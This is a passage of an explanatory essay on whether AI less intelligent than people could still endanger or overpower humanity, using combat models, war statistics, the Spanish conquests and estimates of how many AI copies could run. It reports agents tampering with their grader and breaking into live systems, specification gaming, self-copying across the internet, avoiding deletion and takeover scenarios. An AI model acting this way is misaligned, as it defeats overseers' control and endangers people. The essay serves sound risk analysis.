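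LeCun also argued that the robot would have no interest in survival once it had delivered the coffee. He said that only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and that engineers could correct a goal that turned out badly. Even the most intelligent machine, he added, would be physically vulnerable: "A virus is infinitely less intelligent than you, but it can still kill you." He meant that humans could stop a superintelligence without outthinking it. But his remark makes the same point as the tiger comparison, and it applies equally to an unintelligent AI that endangers humans.

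Russell's best example against LeCun also involved a system of modest intelligence. He said Facebook's platform "is not super-smart but it is super-powerful," because billions of people spend hours a day on it. Yet the company had given it the wrong goal, maximising clicks. LeCun, who worked at Facebook, found this unremarkable because the company had noticed the bad side effects and changed the goal, as it should. Both accounts can be true. Nobody had to be unbelievably stupid to make the error, and although it could be corrected, it had already reached an enormous number of people.

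In 2019 LeCun could also say that essentially no AI system was autonomous, but that is no longer true. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a 2026 OpenAI test in which about 1,200 AI agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Around 700 helped break into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Interfering with a grader looks much more like Russell's button than like a lust for power. This behavior is hard to reconcile with the idea that trouble requires a drive to dominate, though it doesn't show that the agents would have harmed anyone for a better grade.

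Natural selection might still supply such a drive. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry writes that Darwinian selection is a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures and works on software as well as on living things. He thinks the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Breeders can select for docility, as they did with dogs, and Boudry and Simon Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine* that AI development currently resembles domestication. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) likewise predicts that people will decide, at least at first, which systems get computing resources and therefore which lineages grow. The danger would come from AIs that reproduced without human supervision.

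AI that can evolve might be dangerous long before it reaches human-level intelligence, according to a paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They call that level "an arbitrary threshold" in the paper, which Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. Bacteria, for example, endanger humans by evolving resistance to antibiotics. In a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three researchers call for absolute, centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems. Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but thinks they overstate how close it is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that uncertainty is no reason to delay precautions when the damage might be irreversible.

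### Living side by side

Some people accept that AIs may be misaligned but doubt that this would lead to a fight. Animals with conflicting interests often find a way to coexist. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away and catch rodents more easily near the monkeys. People and jellyfish mostly avoid each other. People don't conflict with plankton because they hardly ever think about plankton. On this view, greater ability doesn't make destruction more likely, because whatever makes it easier to destroy a rival may also make it easier to trade with the rival or avoid it.

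Grace also argues that taking over the world is an impractical way to achieve almost any human goal. Ruling the universe might in principle help her find good romance, for example, but it would be so expensive and difficult that the idea is laughable. A takeover would have to be vastly easier for an AI than for a person before it became the obvious way to achieve something ordinary. An AI less intelligent than people is presumably far from that point.

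But counting peaceful pairs of species makes coexistence look safer than it is. Most pairs never compete for the same thing, so they reveal little about the pairs that do. Indifference can also be deadly, as it was for the ants at the dam site. Even a long peace can end, as it did for tigers after tens of thousands of years beside humans. Coexistence can also involve many deaths. Humans and mosquitoes coexist in a fairly stable way, yet mosquitoes kill hundreds of thousands of people a year through the diseases they carry.

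Unlike all these animals, AI depends on the other side to keep it running. The writer Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly for this reason. Lo and Zhao, who work on finance and evolution at MIT, test his idea with a model of two populations, humans and AIs. Some AI activity is aligned, meaning it helps people but leaves the AI fewer resources for copying itself. The rest is self-directed and uses everything to make more copies. Helping looks like a losing strategy, since self-directed systems keep those resources and still share the benefits of a thriving humanity.

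Bad luck that strikes many systems at once can favor AIs that help people. AIs of the same line share software and infrastructure, so one failure can disable them together, and they may then need people to restore them. If people mainly restore the systems that helped them, a helpful line survives the disaster, even though helping put it at a disadvantage in normal times. No AI has to understand this, because the lines that help people last longer.

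The insurance can fail in several ways. People may be unable to tell helpful systems from selfish ones, and below a certain accuracy, selection favours no helpfulness at all. The AIs may become able to restore themselves, and once they can do this well enough, even perfect human judgment makes no difference. People may also stop checking, because it takes effort and those who don't check still enjoy the results. Even where some helpfulness persists, it may be too little to keep the human population from shrinking.

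Lo and Zhao's most relevant result for a weak AI is about systems that can't restore themselves at all. If such systems harm people, the human population shrinks and does fewer repairs, so the AIs dwindle too and the harm eases. Under the model's assumptions, these AIs can't drive humanity to extinction. This supports the reply to the tiger comparison better than anything about intelligence does. But the process works gradually, over many generations of AI, so it doesn't protect against a sudden disaster. A system too limited to see that it depended on people would also have no reason of its own to avoid causing one.

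### How AI differs from a tiger

*Instrumental succession* criticises much speculation about AI for assuming that it will behave like a biological organism. This criticism need not undermine the tiger comparison if the comparison is used only to show that less intelligent things can be dangerous. Predicting the outcome of a conflict requires considering the differences between an AI and a tiger, which don't all favour the same side.

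Copying favours AI, because a program can multiply far faster than an animal that raises a few cubs over two years. Speed does too. MIRI imagines scientist AIs whose only advantage over human scientists is that they think a million times faster. They could make about 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour and 2,700 years in a day. Davis thinks that running faster only saves time, since a slow machine could do the same work eventually. If so, these AIs are no more intelligent than people but would still have an overwhelming advantage in any contest with a deadline. MIRI concedes that thinking isn't always the slow part, since some discoveries might require building a particle accelerator first.

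People build AI systems and decide what to connect them to, whereas nobody designed the tiger's teeth. Davis wants ordinary, well-understood programs to control power grids and nuclear weapons, and he suggests putting a cut-off device inside every robot that the robot can't find or block. An AI less intelligent than its makers should be easier to contain in this way than Bostrom's intelligent adversary. But people can also give a mediocre system abilities that no tiger has.

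| Difference | Tiger | AI | Side it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Raises a few cubs over about two years | Can run as many copies as the available chips allow | AI |
| Speed | Thinks at the pace of an animal brain | Does many mental tasks far faster than people | AI, except where physical work sets the pace |
| Access to knowledge | Learns from its mother and its own experience | Draws on much of what people have written | AI |
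| Being built and equipped by people | Is born with its weapons | Gets its goals, tools and access from people | Humans if they choose carefully, AI if they don't |
| Dependence on human upkeep | Needs only prey, cover and to be left alone | Needs electricity, chips and repairs | Humans, until AI can maintain itself |

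## When the weaker side wins a conflict

Whether an AI's speed, numbers and knowledge could make up for lower intelligence depends on the kind of conflict. Military theorists and economists have built simple models of conflicts between unequal sides. These models describe armies and other human rivals rather than AI, and none has a separate variable for intelligence. In these models, a cleverer side would just have more effective fighters.

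### How far numbers can replace skill

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how numbers and skill combine to decide a battle. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, gives a short derivation. Suppose side A has $x$ fighters and side B has $y$. Each of A's fighters puts $a$ enemies out of action per hour, and each of B's puts out $b$. If everyone can see and shoot at everyone else, each side's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting:

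$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -by, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -ax.$$

Multiply the first equation by $ax$ and the second by $by$. Both right-hand sides become $-abxy$, so subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$ax\frac{dx}{dt} - by\frac{dy}{dt} = 0.$$

The left-hand side is half the rate of change of $ax^2 - by^2$, so this quantity stays constant throughout the battle. If it is positive at the start, $x$ can never reach zero, because the quantity would then be zero or negative. Side A therefore wins whenever $ax^2 > by^2$. This is Lanchester's square law, in which a side's strength is proportional to its skill and to the square of its numbers.

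If each of A's $x$ fighters is one ninth as effective as each of B's $y$ fighters, A wins when $x^2/9 > y^2$, which means A needs more than three times as many fighters. With 400 fighters against 100, A destroys the whole opposing force and has about 265 left. Numbers count for so much because each extra fighter both shoots and gives the enemy one more target to get through.

Greater numbers no longer dilute the enemy's fire when both sides fire blindly into an area, since a larger crowd is easier to hit. Each side's losses then depend on both numbers, so that $dx/dt = -bxy$ and $dy/dt = -axy$, and $ax - by$ stays constant. Under this linear law, fighters one ninth as effective must outnumber their opponents by more than nine to one to win. The same 400 would lose, and about 56 of their 100 opponents would survive. Lanchester thought the linear law also described ancient hand-to-hand combat,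 where a man at the back of the crowd can't reach anyone. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) also states that a modest increase in numbers can make up for poor skill under the square law but not under the linear one.

A large force also loses much of its advantage if it can't fight all at once. In MacKay's example, one side has twice as many units, but the other side's units are three times as effective. The larger side wins a single battle, because $2^2$ is more than 3. But if the smaller side can split the larger one in half and fight each half in turn, the smaller side wins with nearly 60 percent of its units left. Corbett's 298 men could drive the Champawat tigress out of cover because they were all there on the same day, whereas the villagers she killed had mostly met her a few at a time.

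These laws don't fit real battles very well. They appear to fit best at Iwo Jima, the Pacific island that US forces captured in 1945. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) cites a re-analysis in which the square law had an $R^2$ of 0.994, where 1 would be a perfect fit. But the linear law scored 0.90 for the same battle, so a high score is weak evidence that a law is right. The basic laws failed at Kursk, the German–Soviet tank battle of 1943. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) attributes this to chance, which makes real battles diverge from the models.

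MacKay isn't surprised by the poor fits, because the model assumes constant slaughter without tactics, and nobody keeps accurate daily records in those conditions. Researchers have also tried estimating the power to which numbers are raised from the data, and the results vary enormously from battle to battle. One analysis of many battles that MacKay reports implies a power of about 0.7, lower than in either law. At that power, fighters one ninth as effective would need about 23 times the numbers to match their opponents. The laws help show when numbers matter, but anyone who uses the square law to predict that a swarm of mediocre machines would overwhelm people is relying on the assumption most generous to the swarm.

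### How much strength decides

Luck plays no part in Lanchester's equations, so the stronger force always wins. Economists who study lawsuits, elections and wars usually want the weaker side to have some chance, and they use a contest success function. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, discusses the most common kind. If the two sides put in efforts $C_1$ and $C_2$, the first side's chance of winning is

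$$p_1 = \frac{C_1^m}{C_1^m + C_2^m}.$$

The exponent $m$ measures how decisive an advantage is. At $m = 1$ the contest works like a raffle, in which someone who buys a fifth of the tickets wins a fifth of the time. As $m$ approaches zero, effort hardly affects the outcome and the contest becomes a coin toss. As $m$ grows without limit, the side that puts in more effort always wins, as in Lanchester's battles. The exponent is low for a single hand of poker and high for a long chess match.

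| Weaker side's disadvantage | Chance of winning at $m = 0.5$ | At $m = 1$ | At $m = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 41% | 33% | 20% |
| Fourfold | 33% | 20% | 6% |
| Tenfold | 24% | 9% | 1% |

Nobody knows the exponent for a conflict between people and AI, and there is no reason to expect only one. The same two species can be in a contest with a low exponent and a contest with a high one at the same time. When a villager disturbs a tigress in a thicket, humanity's superior resources hardly affect the next few seconds, but over a century they affected almost everything that happened between people and tigers.

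Hirshleifer notes that $p_1$ can stand for a share of the prize instead of the chance of winning all of it. The two readings differ greatly when the prize is human survival, since a 6 percent chance that everybody dies is not the same as the certain death of 6 percent of people.

In this formula, a side that puts in no effort loses everything to an opponent that makes any effort at all. Hirshleifer thinks this is unrealistic where there are places to hide, where information is poor or where the winner gets tired. He proposes a second formula that depends on the difference between the efforts:

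$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(C_2 - C_1)}},$$

where $k$ sets how much a given difference matters. In one of his examples, a prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side spends about 66 on the fight, and the second does best to spend nothing. It still keeps almost 7 percent of the prize, because the winner would have to spend too much to find and seize the rest. Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, shows that contests of this kind can end in peace, submission, insurgency or war, depending on the circumstances. Refuges can protect either side. They could let a weak AI survive, and they are also a reason to expect some people to survive a disaster.

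### Trying again

The table gives a side with a tenfold disadvantage about a 1 percent chance at $m = 2$. That sounds safe if it can try only once. If it can try $n$ times, and each try has the same chance $p$ whatever happened before, its chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, this is about 63 percent. It passes 50 percent at the 69th try.

The calculation assumes that the tries are independent, and there are two common reasons they might not be. The first is that they may all share the same weakness. If a burglar thinks a key has a 1 percent chance of fitting a lock, trying it a hundred times doesn't help, because it either fits or it doesn't. Similarly, a hundred copies of one program using one method may have no better chance than a single copy.

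The other reason is that defenders learn. If the first try has a 1 percent chance of success, and each failure leads the defenders to fix something that cuts the next try's chance by a tenth, the chances run 1 percent, 0.9 percent, 0.81 percent and so on. These add up to 10 percent, so the chance of at least one success stays just under 10 percent however many tries follow. If the defenders didn't learn and the chance stayed at 1 percent per try, enough tries would make disaster probable.

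Attackers can learn too, so whether their next attempt is more or less likely to succeed depends on which side learns faster. The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, describes both sides adapting in Vietnam. After repeatedly losing pitched battles to American firepower, North Vietnamese regular units began getting so close to American troops that the Americans couldn't call in artillery without hitting their own men. The North also moved more of its resources into guerrilla war. When ordinary American operations failed against the guerrillas, the United States turned to a programme for killing their leaders, which badly damaged them.

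Defenders can learn only from attempts they notice and survive. Hardly anyone noticed the snake for most of its spread across Guam. People can adapt after an attack that kills a villager, and usually after one that kills thousands. An attack that killed everyone would leave nobody to adapt, so people can learn to prevent extinction only from failed attempts and smaller disasters.

### Why the poorer side may fight harder

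The weaker side in a conflict has less to fight with, but it may use a larger share of what it has. Hirshleifer (1991) observed in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer or smaller combatants often improve their position relative to richer ones, and explained this by how each side divides its resources between fighting and producing.

Heley (2022), in *The Paradox of Power*, sets out the equations. In the simplest version, everything that either side produces goes into a common pool, and fighting decides who gets what share. If the two sides have $R$ units of resources between them and spend $F_1$ and $F_2$ on fighting, the first side's income at $m = 1$ is

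$$\frac{F_1}{F_1 + F_2}\,(R - F_1 - F_2).$$

The first factor is its share and the second is the size of the pool. If each side chooses its best reply to the other, both spend $R/4$ on fighting, provided the poorer one has that much. For example, if one side has 75 units and the other has 25, both spend 25, which is a third of the richer side's resources and all of the poorer side's. They then split the remaining 50 equally, even though one started with three times as much.

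The poorer side can win because an hour of fighting by either side takes an hour's production out of a pool they share. The poorer side gives up no more by fighting than the richer side does, and the richer side produced most of what they are fighting over. The richer side has the same problem as a country of farmers next to a small band of raiders.

Hirshleifer recognised that the result fails if conflict is decisive enough. With the same 75 and 25 units but an exponent of 4, the poorer side still puts everything into fighting and the richer side puts in about 35 units. The poorer side then gets only about 21 percent of the pool, less than the 25 percent of total resources it started with.

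The paradox also fails when the prize is very large. The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* analyze a model in which two equally skilled nations fight over an outside prize of fixed value. The nations get equal rewards, however unequal their wealth, as long as the poorer one's resources are worth at least a quarter of the prize. If both have less than that, both spend all they have, and their rewards are proportional to their wealth. The paradox therefore depends on the richer side holding something back. People today put almost none of their resources into any contest with AI, because they have other things to do. They would presumably commit more if they saw that their survival was at stake, though that might be too late.

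Some laboratory evidence supports the paradox. *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) tested the model in 24 experiments with 279 people. The results supported the model, according to *The Effects of Conflict Budget on the Intensity of Conflict* (Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam, 2019), which also reports a related experiment of its own. In that experiment, groups of three students competed for 180 tokens, with budgets of 90, 180 or 540 tokens each. In theory, players would bid 40 whatever their budget. The average bids were 46, 70 and 46, so the richest players bid no more on average than the poorest. But everyone in a group had the same budget, so the experiment didn't test rich players against poor ones.

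Both sides may fight harder if today's winner gets an advantage in tomorrow's fight, for instance by taking control of the army and the police. *Fighting against the odds* (Mehlum and Moene, 2005) finds that unequal struggles can then be long and intense, so it is risky to assume that a much weaker opponent will give up.

### When small countries beat large ones

Wars give a rough idea of how often the weaker side wins. Arreguín-Toft studied about 170 wars between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was much stronger. The weaker side won nearly 30 percent of them, and won more often as time went on. He measured strength by multiplying the size of a side's armed forces by its population. He then halved the stronger side's figure, because large powers have commitments elsewhere, and included only wars in which the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's.

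His explanation is about strategy. A direct strategy targets the enemy's armed forces. An indirect one targets the enemy's will to fight, through guerrilla war if the weaker side uses it, or through attacks on civilians if the stronger side does. The stronger side won 76 percent of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, but the weaker side won 63 percent of those in which they used opposite approaches. Wars of opposite approaches also lasted longer, 4.9 years on average against 2.7. He thinks this delay defeats the stronger side because its leaders have promised a quick victory, and support at home collapses when the victory doesn't come.

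His main example is the United States in Vietnam. By his measure, the American side was about 53 times as strong. He argues that the United States had defeated the North militarily by 1969, yet it withdrew in 1973 because American voters had turned against the war.

Andrew Mack had earlier attributed such defeats to motivation, arguing that the stronger side gives up first because only the weaker side is fighting for survival. Arreguín-Toft objects that great powers often behave as if their survival were at stake when it isn't, and that Mack's theory doesn't explain why weaker sides have won more often over time. Other scholars credit the spread of modern small arms, the rise of nationalism or the difficulty democracies have in fighting long wars. These explanations don't exclude one another.

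Arreguín-Toft counts stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side, which inflates the weaker side's record. He had no data on troop numbers or strategies for many civil and colonial wars, and he says his statistics show only a correlation. Guerrillas need somewhere to hide and people who will feed them, so weaker sides that choose guerrilla war may already have advantages that would help them win.

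His percentages also imply that the two sides used opposite approaches in only about 22 of the wars. The weaker side won roughly 14 of those and 36 of the rest. So more than two thirds of the weaker sides' victories came in wars that his theory predicts they would lose.

Part of the answer may be that some of the "weak" winners weren't weak in the ordinary sense. His list of cases records the Second Opium War of 1856–1860 and the Sino-Japanese War of 1894–1895, both of which China lost, as defeats for the stronger side. China counted as stronger only because of its enormous population and army, while Britain, France and Japan had better weapons and organisation. A measure that leaves out weapons will make victories by the better-armed side look like upsets. Comparing humans and AI by intelligence alone could lead to similar surprises.

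In many of these wars, the weaker side could also win without conquering the stronger one. North Vietnam only had to keep fighting until the Americans left. A weak AI that only wanted to avoid deletion would be in a similar position, and Arreguín-Toft's results suggest that it could be hard to get rid of if it had hiding places and human helpers. Taking control of humanity is a much bigger task, and humans could not withdraw from that conflict as the Americans withdrew from Vietnam.

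### The Spanish in Mexico and Peru

The Spanish conquests are better examples of a small force taking over a large society. Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with 600 men, 16 horses and 10 cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, a history textbook. Two years later he held Tenochtitlán, the capital of the Aztec empire. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with fewer than 200 men.

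Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for forecasting AI progress, uses these conquests as precedents for AI in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. He argues that a group can take over the world without first being more powerful than everyone else combined. He adds a third case, Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized a string of ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal at about the same time. In all three cases, he argues, a small force with somewhat better technology and more cunning beat a vastly larger population, despite knowing little about the region and quarrelling internally. Three cases so close together are also hard to attribute to luck or to one commander's genius.

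In his original post for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo wrote that he isn't a historian and that the cases don't prove anything about AI. In the later talk, he said he had since read more history and hadn't changed his overall opinion.

Critics reply that he left out the main cause, disease. People in the Americas had no immunity to smallpox, and Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* says that the epidemic in Tenochtitlán helped Cortés take the city as much as Spanish arms and strategy did. In Peru, smallpox had killed the previous emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and two surviving sons then fought a civil war. By some estimates, the disease eventually killed 60 to 90 percent of the Inca population. Critics also point to Africa, most of which Europeans couldn't conquer until the late nineteenth century, even though they had better weapons there too.

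Kokotajlo answered that Afonso had no help from disease, and that even a population reduced by nine tenths would have vastly outnumbered the Spanish. He suggested that if a small force can normally conquer a region 10,000 times its size, the figure might be 1,000 without the epidemic. If malaria kept Europeans out of Africa, then Africa isn't a case where better weapons failed.

Kokotajlo and his critics disagree about how much power a society loses when it loses most of its people. Kokotajlo assumes that it loses about as much power as population. His critics think it loses far more, because the commanders are dead, nobody brings in the harvest and the survivors are looking after the sick. The critics seem to have the stronger argument, at least for Mexico and Peru. Societies get most of their power from organisation, as Grace's comparison of Alice and Bob suggests, and organisation can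 collapse before the population does.

The other objection is that Cortés's side wasn't so small. Christianity Today's *Hernando Cortés* notes that Cortés retook the capital with new Indian allies after a three-month siege. Most of the fighters on both sides of that war were native to Mexico. Cortés succeeded by joining and then exploiting a conflict among people who vastly outnumbered him. That weakens the claim that 600 men conquered an empire, but the precedent is still hardly reassuring. A small force may need only enough strength to be a useful ally, and many of its allies realize too late what they are helping it build.

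Still, the conquests are poor precedents for an AI that is less intelligent than people. The Spanish were as intelligent as their opponents, and Kokotajlo attributes much of their success to cunning. An AI that couldn't work out which factions hated each other, or when to break a promise, would lack part of what he thinks made them successful. The conquests show that numbers alone don't protect a population, but not that a side with less understanding can take one over. However, smallpox, which has no understanding of anything, killed far more people than the Spanish did.

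### A slight but consistent edge

*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* argues, by contrast, that the better decision-maker wins in the end, even if it is only slightly better. On this view, an AI can take control from humanity without special powers if it makes slightly better choices than people do, consistently and in nearly everything.

The post illustrates this with a version of the video game Dota 2, in which two teams of five compete. Player ratings range from 0 to about 14,000, and the average is 2,000 or a little more. Each additional 1,500 points triples the odds that a player's team will win. The best player is about 12,000 points above average, so if everyone else in the game is average, the odds that the best player's team will win are $3^8$ to 1, or 6,561 to 1. The real odds may be longer, since experts make hardly any mistakes that a weaker player could exploit.

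But eight steps is a very large advantage. A player one step above average wins three games out of four, so the other team still wins often. The example shows that such an advantage is decisive, which few people would dispute.

A slight edge can be decisive in another way, by adding up over many rounds. Suppose two players bet one chip a round until one of them has all the chips, and the better player wins 51 percent of the rounds. If that player starts with $i$ of the $N$ chips, the chance of ending up with all of them is

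$$\frac{1 - (0.49/0.51)^i}{1 - (0.49/0.51)^N}.$$

If two players start with 100 chips each, the better player wins everything about 98 percent of the time, but if the better player starts with 10 chips against 990, they go broke about two times in three. A slight edge is therefore decisive only for a player with enough chips to survive a run of bad luck. An AI slightly more intelligent than people would start out like the player with very few chips, because people own nearly everything.

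If people are the better players and also hold the 990 chips, an AI that wins 49 percent of the rounds has almost no chance of winning the game. This supports the reply to the tiger comparison well, because the side that is both richer and more intelligent almost always wins a long contest of many small rounds.

This is true only if neither side can lose more than one chip in a round. Suppose that in every round the AI also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a move that wins the whole game. The AI is no more skilled than before and still usually goes broke, but it now wins about a quarter of the games. The humans' small advantage in each round protects them from slow defeat, but not from a rare move that they can't recover from.

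### Conditions that favour the weaker side

A side that is weaker in intelligence, numbers or wealth has a better chance of winning when more of the following are true.

- It can bring all its numbers to bear at once, or it can keep the stronger side from doing so.
- The outcome of a single encounter depends more on surprise or luck than on overall strength.
- It survives its failures and can try again in different ways, while the defenders don't notice or don't learn.
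- One success is enough, because the damage is too great for the stronger side to recover.
- It puts most of its effort into the conflict, and the stronger side is busy with other things.
- It has somewhere to hide and people who help it, knowingly or not.
- The stronger side can't or won't use its full strength, for example because doing so would hurt its own people.
- The stronger side is divided, or something else has already weakened it.
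- It only has to survive or cause harm, and doesn't need to take control.
- It has an advantage that the usual measure of strength leaves out, as Japan's modern weapons did against China's larger population.

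## Many copies of an AI no smarter than a person

Numbers may be the easiest of these advantages for an AI to acquire, because anyone with enough chips can run a second copy of a program as soon as the first one works. Holden Karnofsky used this point to argue in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs with merely human abilities could defeat humanity, by which he meant killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone.

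Karnofsky supposes that, for some weird reason, people keep building AIs that plan and do research about as well as humans do, and that these AIs work together to overthrow humanity. He leaves aside whether they would want to. The first company to build such an AI could run an enormous number of copies. The copies could earn money to rent more chips and find ways to run more copies on each chip. In time they might have an economy as large as the human one and use it to develop weapons. He compares them to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilization over the internet. Most people would worry about that, even though the attackers would have no bodies on Earth and would be no smarter than other people.

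### Counting the copies

Karnofsky's estimate depends on the fact that it takes far more computation to train an AI than to run it, much as it cost Microsoft a fortune to develop Windows but costs a user very little to run it. Computation is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. He took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036. Training it would take about $10^{30}$ FLOP, and running one copy would take about $10^{14}$ FLOP per second. The computation used for training could therefore run a single copy for

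$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds}.$$

A year has about $3.15 \times 10^7$ seconds, so this is

$$\frac{10^{16}}{3.15 \times 10^7} \approx 320\ \text{million years}.$$

The company could run 320 million copies for a year each instead of one copy for 320 million years. The copies would outnumber the US armed forces, including reserves, by over 100 to 1, and would equal about 6 percent of the world's working-age population.

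Both inputs are guesses, and the estimated number of copies changes in proportion to them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that xAI used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to train its model Grok 4. If that were enough for human-level AI and each copy still took the same amount of compute to run, the company could run only about 160,000 copies for a year. *Counting AGIs* points out that if human-level AI takes a great deal of compute to run, the world might be virtually unchanged just after its arrival.

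José Luis Ricón objected in Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* (2022) that copies also need memory. The language model GPT-3 takes up about 350 gigabytes, and OpenAI supposedly trained it on 1,024 chips that hold up to 32 gigabytes each. These chips were fast enough to run very roughly 100,000 copies at about a word a second, but they had room for only about 90. Even when Ricón allowed for a 100-fold gain in efficiency in the future, he got only thousands of copies.

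In his count, he assumes that every copy needs its own set of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But companies that run chatbots load one set and use it for many conversations at once, so each extra copy needs much less memory than the first. Memory still limits how many copies a chip can run. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, therefore compares chips by their memory and how well they communicate, as well as by raw speed.

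Researchers can now estimate how many AI agents could run by counting chips, without considering the cost of training. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses projected memory shipments to estimate how many AI chips manufacturers could make from 2025 through 2027, then multiplies by the number of agents each chip could run at once. An agent that runs nonstop works 168 hours a week, as much as 4.2 people who each work 40. Running today's best models, these chips could supply as many working hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees.

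| Estimate | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2022 | Copies that could run for a year on the computation used in training | About 320 million |
| Li and Bye, best models | Full-time workers whose hours the chips made in 2025–2027 could match | 140–700 million |
| Li and Bye, a cheaper model | The same | About 8 billion |

The estimates are similar in size, but they measure different things. Karnofsky's is for a single company and a hypothetical machine, while Li and Bye's covers chips made for the whole industry and models that people already use. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* earlier estimated about 7 million for one company, with a range from 400,000 to around 300 million.

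Such figures also go out of date quickly. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, as Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. If the capacity to run agents kept growing at that pace, an estimate ten times too high today would be correct in about 18 months.

The hardware for Karnofsky's population of AI copies is arriving about a decade earlier than he assumed, but the copies can't yet fully replace people. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

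### Why no single person takes over the world

Billions of human-level minds already exist, and none has taken over the world. The forum post *How dangerous is human-level AI?* discusses the reasons and considers which would also stop an AI.

Most people don't want to rule the world, and those who do find it exhausting to try. An AI has no obvious equivalent of fatigue. People also fear prison, death and the hatred of everyone they know. An AI might be similarly deterred if it expected its engineers to delete it after a failed attempt. The post gives the example of an AI that wants to make paperclips and knows it will be shut down at the end of the year. Its best plan may be to run its one factory until then. But copying weakens this deterrent. Unlike a person, who has only one life to risk, an AI that cares only about paperclips loses very little when engineers delete one copy in a million.

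Competition would hold back an AI much as it holds back people. If there were an easy way to take over the world, somebody would probably have used it already. Rivals seize any new opportunity, helpers want a share of the profits and governments tax what is left. A human-level AI could start an online business, but there is no particular reason to expect it to earn more than businesses run by people, especially if other AIs are competing with it.

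A person's lack of trusted allies may be the most important difference. A dictator needs an army, and has to keep the soldiers from stealing supplies, joining the enemy or staging a coup. One commenter on the post suggests that completely loyal copies would remove this problem, because an army of them wouldn't rebel and a company staffed by them wouldn't lose workers to a competitor that paid more.

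Another commenter thinks that anyone trying to take over the world faces a thousand small obstacles, each with a 1 percent chance of stopping them. The chance of getting past them all is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004 percent. The commenter suggests that one of a thousand human-level AIs with this ambition might succeed, but on these numbers the chance of at least one success is about 4 percent. With 100,000 AIs it is about 99 percent, provided that their chances of success are independent and people learn nothing from the failures.

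An AI that succeeded would still need electricity and replacements for broken hard drives. The post argues that a merely human-level AI wouldn't last long if it killed everyone before solving these problems. That makes extinction harder to achieve than a catastrophe, even for many copies.

### Danger without an intelligence explosion

Krakovna (2015), in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, argues that advanced AI would threaten humanity's existence even if an intelligence explosion were impossible. In such an explosion, machines would design ever better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. Many people who dismiss AI risk associate it with this scenario, which Krakovna thinks is fairly likely.

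Several of her reasons concern goals. An AI may do what its makers asked for instead of what they wanted. In one experiment, researchers set a program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. It instead built a makeshift radio that picked up the signal from nearby computers. A self-driving car told to reach the airport as fast as possible might ignore speed limits and pedestrians. Even an AI that understood human values perfectly might not adopt them. People understand what evolution shaped them to do, but they often satisfy the urges it gave them in ways that don't serve that end, for example by eating sugar.

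Krakovna also argues that AI would be hard to contain. If it had internet access, it could break into thousands of computers and copy itself onto them, as viruses already do. Researchers might skip precautions they find inconvenient. Even without an intelligence explosion, AI could reach or pass human intelligence over months or years, which may be too fast for governments to respond.

Krakovna expects companies to have strong incentives to keep improving AI past human intelligence, so part of her argument is about more intelligent systems that arrive gradually. That part doesn't apply to an AI that stays at human level or below, but her points about mistaken goals and containment still apply.

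Ricón is less worried about AI copying itself across the internet. Large models don't fit on ordinary home computers, and splitting one among many of them would make it very slow. It could move only to large data centres, whose owners tend to have good security. A reviewer of his essay pointed to a simulation in which training a large model over the internet took only 1.3 to 3.5 times as long with chips spread across eight cities on three continents. Ricón replied that people who own such chips are probably more careful than most. Security is also getting harder to maintain. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

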